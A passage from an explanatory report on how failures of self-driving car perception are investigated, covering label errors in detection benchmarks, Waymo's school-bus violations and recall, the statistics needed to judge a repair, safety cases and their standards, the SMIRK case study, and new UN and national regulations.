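The improvement doesn't show that the written explanations were right, because choosing images by resemblance, without using the explanations, worked just as well. Some explanations were probably wrong. According to one, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that these objects had hidden part of the dog, or that the detector had found only part of the dog. Two of the six engineers said that the explanations could be superficial. Successful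 retraining can therefore confirm that a group of errors belongs together without showing what caused them.

### Misses that the labels hide

Another engineer noticed that the detector had found a car that the person labelling the image had overlooked. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how common such label errors are by having people relabel four widely used image collections, including the German street scenes in KITTI. Several people in turn marked every possible object, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained.

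Experts then checked 600 randomly chosen KITTI images and found that the original labels had left out 41.5% of the visible objects, while the new labels left out 11.6%. The first figure is high partly because the experts counted objects in areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care".

Most of the missing objects were small or ambiguous. Of the 22,710 objects that the relabelling found missing from KITTI's original labels, only 961 were at least 40 pixels high and clear enough that the people judging them largely agreed. Small objects are important for stop signs, though, because a sign more than 50 metres away is less than 40 pixels wide in the Qualcomm camera described earlier.

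Missing labels distort a detector's measured miss rate. Suppose a set of images shows 100 stop signs, of which 60 have labels. The detector finds 54 of the labelled signs and 10 of the 40 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 10%, because it missed 6 of the 60 labelled signs. Its true miss rate is 36%, because it missed 36 of all 100. The 10 unlabelled signs that it found also count as false alarms.

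Penquitt and colleagues found large effects on real detectors. YOLOv8, trained on KITTI's original labels, had an average precision of 0.747 against those labels and 0.267 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, improved from 0.292 to 0.394 and moved from fourth place to first among six detectors. The researchers describe the rankings as largely stable, which is true of the two collections of everyday photographs but not of the two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes.

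YOLOv8 probably did badly because it had learned from the original labels to ignore the kinds of objects they left out. If so, engineers would have to correct the labels and retrain the network, because the fault would not be in its design.

Software can help find label errors. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested lists the detector's boxes that match no label, starting with the highest scores. At its best setting on KITTI, 57% of the listed boxes pointed to real label errors, and the list included 62% of all label errors. But this method can't find an object that both the labeller and the detector missed.

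### Checking what the repair broke

Any change to the software may also break something that worked before, so engineers rerun old tests on the new version, which is called regression testing. The overall miss rate can fall even when the change causes new misses. If the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 signs and the new one misses 80 of the same 10,000, the new one may detect 20 signs that the old one missed and add no new misses, or it may detect 70 and add 50. Engineers need to compare the versions sign by sign and find out what any newly missed signs have in common.

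They also have to test the whole car, because an improvement in one program can disrupt another that relies on its output. Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past stopped school buses in 2025, and the company later traced some of these violations to such a change.

### Why Waymo's taxis passed school buses

A school bus in the United States stops traffic with flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from its left side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the taxi first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side.

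Waymo initially said this happened because the taxi had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo over school bus safety*. That is plausible for the beginning of the manoeuvre, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. It is less convincing for the rest, because the taxi then crossed in front of the bus and drove along its left side. A stopped school bus with students getting off is also a good reason to wait, even if the lights are out of view.

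In December Waymo gave a different explanation for a wider set of violations. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, states that the company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

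On this account, the cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. The feature that made them drive on was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. The problem arose from the combination of that feature and the new prediction method, so engineers who tested only the new method might have found it more accurate and still missed the problem.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed a repair in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had a suitable fix and would file a recall. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to file one.

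Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, met an oncoming school bus on a clear, dry morning. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The taxi stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it during the same stop.

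If the agent had answered correctly, the taxi would presumably have stayed where it was. But the agent's mistake doesn't explain why the software needed the agent's help with flashing lights and extended stop arms in good visibility. This violation required both the software's uncertainty and the wrong answer, so fixing either would have prevented it, as with the camera and map failures in the earlier example. To explain why the agent answered wrongly, investigators would need to know what the agent could see on the screen and when. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

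### Which incidents each explanation covers

The recall explanation fits some of the recorded violations well. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes videos of six incidents. In at least three, a Waymo taxi crossed a double yellow line to go around the bus, and in the others it slowed or stopped briefly before continuing.

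A car that never slowed down doesn't fit the defect described in the recall. Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show no visible stopping or slowing. Kris Hafezizadeh, who is in charge of transport for Austin's school district, said that some of the cars didn't stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. This is weaker evidence, because the recall also covers cars that slow without stopping. In the first event that Waymo linked to the defect, the car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on.

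Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. If any of the six violations happened before 20 August, they need another explanation.

The recall report links 12 citations to the defect, but the two districts had recorded 25 violations by 20 November, six in Atlanta and 19 in Austin. Some of the other 13 may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, but the report doesn't account for them.

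Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers to Waymo, states that five of the Austin violations came after Waymo said on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. The five violations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Waymo didn't finish installing the repair until 17 November. An investigator would have to check which software each car was running at the time of its violation.

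Later violations don't have this problem, because every affected car had the repair by then. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December as well as the one on 12 January.

Waymo may also have suspected that its cars had trouble recognising the signals. It told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". That data would be of little use if the only fault were the feature that kept cars from blocking buses.

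| Explanation | What it could cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The signals weren't visible from the car's angle | The start of the Atlanta manoeuvre | Cars with a clear view of the lights or stop arm |
| A changed prediction method made the car move out of the bus's way | Cars that slowed or stopped and then drove on, from the August release until the repair | Cars that never slowed, any violation before the release, and any with another cause after the repair |
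| A remote assistant gave the wrong answer | The Austin violation of 12 January | Cars that never asked, or that drove on before getting an answer |

The cars therefore passed stopped school buses for at least two reasons, if the recall report is right about the first. The January taxi had the repaired software, and it drove on because of a person's answer to its question. Trouble recognising the signals may be a third reason. It would explain both why some cars never slowed and why the January taxi sent a question, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

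Waymo could test the recall explanation by replaying every recorded violation with only the November change to the blocking feature. The explanation would account for the violations that disappear, and the others would need a different one. Results on the road after the repair can't separate the two groups as cleanly, because the November release also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for a cause for each incident and the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered.

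### How many clean encounters a repair needs

The number of encounters is essential for judging a repair. If a car violates the law in a share p of its encounters with stopped school buses, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no violations in n encounters is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

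p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 encounters without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 (the 95% upper limit).

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as citing "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. The last column of the table assumes 3,000 encounters a week.

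| To show a violation rate below | Clean encounters needed | Time at 3,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1 week |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10 weeks |

A single violation increases the number of encounters needed. With one violation in n encounters, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 encounters.

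These numbers are too optimistic if the encounters resemble one another. If a taxi passes the same bus at the same stop 20 mornings in a month, those encounters are not 20 independent tests. Rare situations also need to be counted separately. Suppose one encounter in 200 involves a car approaching from a side street, as in Atlanta. Then 30,000 encounters without a violation include only 150 of that kind, and the violation rate for them could still be as high as 2%.

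The same calculation shows that a short trial can prove little. In early December 2025, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Even if a car had met a bus every minute without a mistake, the 240 encounters would have shown only that the violation rate was below about 1 in 80. The trial may still have helped Waymo collect images of the lights. According to Hafezizadeh, the district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

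Violation counts are hard to interpret without the number of encounters, even when they fall. Austin's district counted 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week, and 24 by the middle of January. Excluding two weeks for the winter holidays, that is five more in about six school weeks, compared with nine expected at the old rate. If violations occur at random, an unchanged rate would produce five or fewer about one time in nine, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

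### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the violations that followed it. The agency found that most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair, but gave no numbers.

The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. Only eight weeks passed between the first event that Waymo linked to the defect and the end of the installation, while almost a year passed between the end of the installation and the query. If 40 incidents had happened in those eight weeks and 60 in the 35 or so school weeks afterwards, the rate would have fallen from 5 a week to 1.7. Districts may also have reported more violations once they knew to look for them. But if the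 repair had removed the only cause, there should have been hardly any incidents afterwards.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times. This is better evidence than its earlier assurances because it covers several months. Assuming 3,000 encounters a week, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November would give about 60,000 encounters. If every violation led to a citation, the 3/n rule would put the violation rate below 1 in 20,000 encounters.

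However, not every violation leads to a citation. The first event that Waymo linked to the defect did not lead to one, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, but other districts may have none. If only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the upper limit rises to 1 in 2,000. Waymo could give a much better estimate of the rate by publishing the violations it found through monitoring, along with the number of encounters. Companies can track such a rate continuously as a safety performance indicator.

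The calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same. If Waymo changed how its cars behave around school buses in August, clean encounters from April are weak evidence about the current version. The cars had already driven about 100 million miles when a new release introduced the defect.

Comparisons with human drivers have the same gap. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Peña said that the November updates had made Waymo perform better than human drivers around school buses, but gave no rates for either. Koopman argued the opposite. He divided Austin's 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 Waymo cars, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars, and estimated the figure for human drivers at roughly 1%. But a taxi may be on the road all day and meet many more school buses than a private car, so a fair comparison would divide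 violations by the number of encounters for both.

Until the evidence is complete, a company can keep its cars away from the situation they handle badly. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo refused, arguing that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo did restrict where and when its cars drove as an interim remedy for a different problem, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. With a similar restriction around school buses, Waymo would have lost some rides at busy times of day, but children would have been protected from any cause that the November repair had missed.

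## Revising the safety case

After repairing a fault, a company still has to work out why it had believed the car was safe. Companies set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a car misses a stop sign, a claim in that argument may be false. If so, engineers have to find the claim, correct it and recheck whatever depended on it.

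### An argument that a taxi stops at stop signs

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain in a set of templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes work on wet roads". Evidence is a set of facts, such as test results, and an argument is the reason those facts support the claim. "The car is safe" is too vague to test, so engineers make it more precise and divide it into smaller claims until they reach ones that evidence can support directly.

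The main claim for a hypothetical driverless taxi might be that, on mapped city streets, it fails to stop for at most 1 in 50,000 of the stop signs that apply to it. The table divides this claim into three parts.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software learns of the sign in time, from the camera or the map, at all but 1 in 100,000 signs | The camera misses 1 sign in 100 and the map lacks 1 in 1,000 | The camera and the map may miss the same signs |
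| It wrongly dismisses no more than 1 in 200,000 of those signs as applying to another lane | Tests at junctions with side streets | The tests may include few oddly shaped junctions |
| It then fails to stop at the line at no more than 1 in 200,000 | Simulations and track tests | Real roads may be more slippery |

If the list is complete, the failure rate can't exceed the sum of the three limits, which is 1 in 50,000. The first limit holds only if the camera and the map fail independently. If they share recognition software, both could miss the same signs, up to 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times the limit in the main claim.

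Bloomfield and colleagues call a recorded reason for doubt a defeater. Some are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a video of the taxi running a stop sign. Others, such as the shared recognition software, are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Recording both kinds in the safety case gives engineers a place to start investigating when a car fails.

### Which standard covers which fault

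Four standards cover different parts of this argument. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with malfunctions. If a camera cable works loose and the car misses a stop sign, the engineers should have considered that fault under ISO 26262.

A car can also miss a sign when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as built but perform too poorly in some triggering condition, such as a low sun or an ambulance that partly hides the sign, as in the NIST tests. It also covers Uber's failure to design for people crossing away from crosswalks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) notes that the standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. Relying on driver assistance on an unsuitable road, as the driver did at Key Largo, would probably count as foreseeable misuse.

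Under ISO 21448, engineers test the dangerous situations they know about and search for others. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. A crash in unexpected conditions adds a new situation to the list of known ones.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. It is the most relevant of the four if a detector misses signs in patchy shade because its training images contained few of them. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for an automated vehicle as a whole. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a standard that sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. A company that follows UL 4600 may therefore still have to decide how many missed signs are acceptable.

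### From a crash to a limit on misses

That decision is difficult because detector tests count errors in images, while the main claims in a safety case are about crashes. The templates from Bloomfield and colleagues include a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that the templates don't show how the 87% affects the crash rate. It proposes a method for connecting the two, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, and applies it to a car approaching a stopped car.

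The method works backwards from an imagined crash. A car travelling at 25 mph begins to brake gently 34.7 metres from a stopped car, so that it will stop 4 metres behind it. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that would make a crash unavoidable. In the worst case, the interruption begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and lasts 0.48 seconds.

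Readers can check the numbers by hand. At 19.65 metres from the stopped car, the self-driving car has slowed to about 18 mph. If its software then loses track of the stopped car and accelerates at 3.02 metres per second squared for 0.48 seconds, the self-driving car reaches 21 mph with 15.5 metres left. At its hardest braking, 2.86 metres per second squared, it needs 15.4 metres to stop.

The car's lidar detector processes ten scans a second, so 0.48 seconds is about five scans. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, so the crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses during one approach. That number becomes the limit for the detector.

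The limit applies only to this car and this situation. A car that could brake at 7 metres per second squared would need just over 6 metres to stop from 21 mph, so it could tolerate a longer interruption. If the tracker dropped objects after three misses, the limit would be eight misses instead of 14.

### What an average miss rate hides

Suppose a detector misses the stopped car in one image in ten, each miss is independent, and the approach lasts 55 images, the longest in the study. The chance of a dangerous sequence depends heavily on which sequences count as dangerous.

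| Dangerous sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| 14 misses in a row, starting at one particular image | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 14 misses in a row, anywhere in the approach | about 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Any 14 misses during the approach, in a row or not | about 8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Salay and colleagues use the last definition because some interrupted sequences are dangerous too. This definition is cautious because it also includes harmless sequences, such as two separate runs of nine misses that the tracker can handle.

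The first two probabilities are tiny, but they don't show that the detector is safe if the misses have a common cause. Suppose something hides the stopped car from the sensor throughout one approach in every 10,000. The detector misses the car in every image from those approaches, so the true rate of dangerous sequences is at least about 10⁻⁴, more than 200 million times the rate in the second row.

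The problem would barely show in the average miss rate, because these approaches raise it only from 10% to 10.009%. A detector that worked perfectly on nine approaches and missed everything on the tenth would also have a 10% average miss rate, but it would cause a crash on one approach in ten. An average detection score therefore can't support a claim about crashes unless the engineers also know how the misses are grouped. They should report how many approaches contained long runs of misses.

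Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat misses in successive scans as independent for typical cars, but they acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably miss it in every later scan.

Their own results show a different problem with small samples. On street scenes from the KITTI collection, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scans and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, which is larger for the smaller sample, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. At the higher rates, the chance of at least 14 misses was 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per ordinary approach and 2.06 × 10⁻³ per crowded one. Weighting these by how often crowded scenes occur gave an overall chance of about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

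Although the detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, they account for almost 90% of that total because the team tested only 67 crowded scans, which made the allowance for error large. With 1,479 crowded scans and the same 4.5% miss rate, the total would have fallen to about 1 in 90,000. The calculation is more useful for showing where to test next than for finding weaknesses in the detector.

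Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 would not be good enough. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, so the limit would allow a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The real crash rate could be much lower, because they count every sequence of 14 misses as a crash. It could also be higher if misses come in groups.

### Rules for when a detector is unreliable

If misses are concentrated in certain conditions, a company can keep its cars out of those conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a way to write such conditions as readable rules. It reuses the stopped-car example, again with nine misses to lose the track and five more to crash, and applies it to a camera detector.

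Each rule contains an example of driving conditions and a prediction of whether the detector will miss something in similar conditions. The rules are called fuzzy because conditions can resemble the example to any degree between 0 and 1:

resemblance = 1 ÷ (1 + d² ÷ σ²)

Here d is the distance between the current conditions and the example, and σ measures the spread of the conditions already grouped with that example. The resemblance is 0.5 when d equals σ and 0.2 when d is twice σ.

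Salvi and colleagues used street images labelled with the weather, the type of road and the time of day, and added measurements such as brightness and contrast. Their program took one image at a time and either added it to an existing group or started a new one. After 6,127 images it had ten groups, each with its own rule. Eight rules predicted reliable detection. The two that did not covered very dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights and city streets under overcast skies by day.

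The second exception is surprising because one of the eight "reliable" rules describes a snowy city street. The rules show where misses were common, but not why. An overcast street may have contained more objects to miss, so an engineer can't conclude from the rule alone that the clouds caused the misses.

Salvi and colleagues removed the two unreliable conditions from the detector's approved operating conditions and repeated the safety calculation for the other eight. This gave an upper limit of 0.23 on the rate of dangerous misses when approaching a stopped car, compared with about 0.0001 in the original study. The new limit can't support a claim of safety, because it allows a crash in almost one approach in four. They leave the judgment to a human expert and suggest further training if the expert rejects the result.

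They also tested the rules as a live warning system, alongside other programs trained on the same data and one that raised alarms at random. The table shows how each did on dangerous misses. The shares in the middle column are calculated from the study's published scores.

| Warning system | Dangerous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
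| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |

The fuzzy rules caught none of the dangerous misses, which doesn't fit the abstract's statement that the rules increased safety more than the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain once they excluded the two unreliable conditions. The neural network isn't clearly better than chance, since random alarms on 77% of images would catch about 77% of the dangerous misses. The test images contained only about a dozen dangerous misses, too few to rank the systems.

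The rules are more promising for stating operating conditions in terms that people can read and dispute. An expert can look at the example image for each rule and ask whether the car should be driving there.

### SMIRK: a safety case that anyone can check

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, so the one Borg and colleagues published for SMIRK is unusually useful. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. The team released SMIRK's code, 185 gigabytes of images and the full safety argument for its pedestrian recognition. They followed AMLAS, guidance from the University of York that lists 34 items a safety case for machine learning should contain.

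SMIRK's stated operating conditions are a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects something that the car would hit within four seconds, a camera detector checks whether it is a person. A second network, an anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, to prevent braking for false detections. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

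The SMIRK team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason, and set numerical requirements for each. For example, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. The team took that figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it worked, whereas Salay and colleagues derived their limit of 14 misses from a crash.

Engineers from a different company tested the detector on three simulated people it had never encountered: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The table shows results for pedestrians within 80 metres.

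| | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 210 of 152,186 (0.14%) | 2,972 of 152,186 (2.0%) |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector removed most of the false detections but caused 14 times as many misses. Over all distances it added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker, although Borg and colleagues single out children as the most difficult group. The training images showed a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business casual, so the worker's clothes may have looked anomalous. The team's log of known errors does not mention him.

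This fault would be worse on the road than it looks from the 2.0%. SMIRK follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after one wrong rejection it would ignore the worker for the rest of the approach.

The last row of the table also shows that misses come in groups. If they were independent, a miss rate of 2.0% would produce two or more misses in about 0.4% of five-image sequences. The actual share was six times as high. For the detector alone, it was about 70 times as high as it would be if misses were independent, even in a simulator with clear weather and no other traffic.

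The same row of the results table mistakenly uses a limit of 3% and records a pass. SMIRK's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of such sequences, and SMIRK does not meet it.

In tests of the whole system, the car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with a cone, cube or other shape. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the pedestrian scenarios. In one, the person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the collision. The test counted as a pass because the requirement was to start braking. A reader who saw only the verdict might assume nobody had been hit.

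The safety case provides little evidence about hidden pedestrians. Its "occluded" category covers people partly outside the camera's view, and SMIRK missed 22% of those. No test placed a person behind a parked van, because the operating conditions exclude vans. If a system like SMIRK missed such a person on a real road, the false claim in its safety case would be that drivers use it only in the stated conditions. Tesla's Autopilot was also used outside its stated conditions at Key Largo.

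### Counting a failure against a claim

One missed stop sign disproves the claim that a taxi always stops, but not the claim that it fails to stop at no more than 1 sign in 50,000, which allows for some failures. To test the second claim, the company has to keep counting how many stop signs the taxi encounters and how many it misses.

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a preset limit that the company tracks because a claim in the safety case depends on it. If a fleet passes a million stop signs a day, the main claim for the invented taxi allows 20 failures a day. An average of 40 would show that the claim is false, whatever the test results were before launch. A car that misses a sign has no record of passing one, so the company has to find those failures without relying on the detector, for example by comparing the cars' paths with a newly surveyed map.

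Indicators for the smaller claims can give earlier and more specific warnings. Suppose surveyors find 500 stop signs missing from the taxi company's map, and the logs show that the cameras also missed 100 of them. If the cameras and the map failed independently, the cameras should have missed about five. With 100 missed, the chance that both fail is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and the main claim is false. This would be true even if traffic ahead had happened to stop the taxi at all of those signs.

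An assumption can also become false without any change to the car. In the stopped-car study, crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the test data, which came from Karlsruhe, Germany. If the company started a service in a city where 20% of scenes were crowded, the calculated risk per approach would be about four times as high.

When a car fails, engineers should record the failure as a defeater of the claim it challenges and keep it there until they have dealt with it. They can repair the car and collect new evidence, narrow the claim (for example, by excluding streets near schools at drop-off time), or argue that the failure falls within the permitted rate. That argument is valid only if the calculation of the failure rate already included the cause. A new cause shows that the calculation was incomplete, even if the total number of failures is still acceptable.

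The failure in the first section, where a taxi's detector lost a sign in a tree's shadow, would cast doubt on the first claim in the stop-sign argument. The engineers would have to find out how often signs stand in patchy shade and how often the detector loses them there. They would also have to check whether the same shade affected the survey cars that made the map.

A software change can make some of the evidence in a safety case invalid. According to Salay and colleagues, an advantage of their method is that engineers who replace a detector need to recalculate only its miss rates, and the rest of the argument updates automatically. But the method assumes that every other part of the system works as designed. That assumption can fail, as it did in the case of Waymo's school bus recall, where a new prediction method disrupted a feature that had worked before. Engineers need new evidence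 for the assumption after every major release, or the updated figures will look more reliable than they are.

### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want the car to be approved, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. The errors in SMIRK's results table and in the abstract on fuzzy rules both make the system under test look better. Two examples prove little, and there is no reason to suspect dishonesty, but people tend to overlook errors like these when they welcome the result.

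Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. They held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. SMIRK had separate testers and formal document reviews, but these did not catch the 3% limit. A more reliable safeguard would be to have someone with no stake in the project set the limits before the tests and check the verdicts against them afterwards.

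Outsiders usually can't check a company's safety case. Aurora, which develops self-driving vehicles, published a framework in 2021 that starts from the claim that its system is acceptably safe and divides that claim into smaller ones. Salay and colleagues note that even the most detailed claims remain general. One is that "the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". A reader of such a framework can look for missing topics but can't tell whether any of the claims are true.

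Companies can reply that the evidence contains trade secrets and that regulators can read it in confidence. They also worry about liability. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply it, even for a system that runs only in a simulator. These are fair reasons to withhold source code and detailed test data, but weaker reasons to withhold safety performance indicators, because counts of the stop signs a fleet encountered and ran would reveal little about how the software works.

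A safety case covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, which is the hardest objection to answer. Salay and colleagues set aside part of the permitted risk for dangers that nobody listed. They suggest estimating that part from NHTSA's list of crash types, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But they acknowledge that the list describes crashes by human drivers. Software can fail in other ways, as Waymo's did around school buses.

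Searching for unknown dangers before launch, as ISO 21448 requires, reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Defenders of safety cases can point out that a fixed list of tests has the same weakness and is harder to update. That is a good answer as long as the company revises the case when its cars fail.

### Where the law requires one

International rules now take the same approach. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they require a safety case and cover Levels 3 to 5, so they don't apply to Level 2 driver assistance such as Tesla's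 Autopilot.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their cars on the road. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Authorities will therefore have to judge arguments like the one for the invented taxi, including whether the camera and the map fail independently.

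Neither set of rules is binding on companies everywhere yet. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put the Global Technical Regulation into effect through its own rules.

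The European Union supported the UN rules and already had its own regulation, 2022/1426, for approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation requires manufacturers to document a safety concept, which the approval authority assesses, and to have their safety management audited. These requirements serve much the same purpose as a safety case.

In Great Britain, driverless pilot services need exemptions from ordinary vehicle rules, including the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) makes a documented safety case a condition of these exemptions, and its assessors use the draft UN regulation as a guide. The remaining provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are due to take effect in late 2027.

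Pilot operators must also report safety-relevant events, and must give first notice of the most urgent ones within 24 hours of learning of them. Reportable events include traffic violations as well as collisions, so a taxi that ran a stop sign without hitting anything could still give the authorities a reason to question its safety case. Passenger services need a separate permit, under regulations in force since 15 May 2026. In *Expert comment*, Khastgir welcomes the short initial permits and the periodic reassessment of operators, which give operators regular deadlines for updating the safety case.

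## Answering to outside investigators

Besides the authorities that assess safety cases, other outsiders want to know why a car failed. After a serious crash, the company usually investigates first, and NHTSA, the NTSB and a civil court may follow. They can all use the same log and still name different causes, because each needs the answer for a different purpose.

| Who investigates | Aim | Powers | Standard of proof | What tends to count as the cause |
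|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Repair the car and protect the business | Full access to its own staff and data | Whatever the company and its consultants choose | A fault that engineers can repair |
| NHTSA | Find safety defects and have them remedied | Can demand answers, impose penalties and order a recall | An unreasonable risk to safety, which it must prove if the company goes to court | A defect shared by many vehicles |
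| NTSB | Prevent similar accidents | Can subpoena evidence, but only recommend changes | No fixed standard; its board votes on the probable cause | Anything that contributed, including management and regulation |
| Civil court | Decide who must pay | Can order companies to hand over evidence and pay damages | More likely than not | A defect or careless act that led to the harm |

NHTSA can act before anyone knows why a part fails. In 1975, a US appeals court held in a case about General Motors truck wheels that a significant number of failures can establish a defect even without an engineering explanation. If a company's cars kept running stop signs in patchy shade, NHTSA could seek a recall without learning whether the detector or the tracker was at fault. It would still need the explanation to judge whether the repair was adequate, and it now has this difficulty with Waymo and school buses.

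A court can also accept less certainty than an engineer would. An engineer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the detector caused a miss would want more tests, but 60% is enough to win an ordinary claim for damages. Many cases settle before a court decides what caused the miss.

### The NTSB's party system

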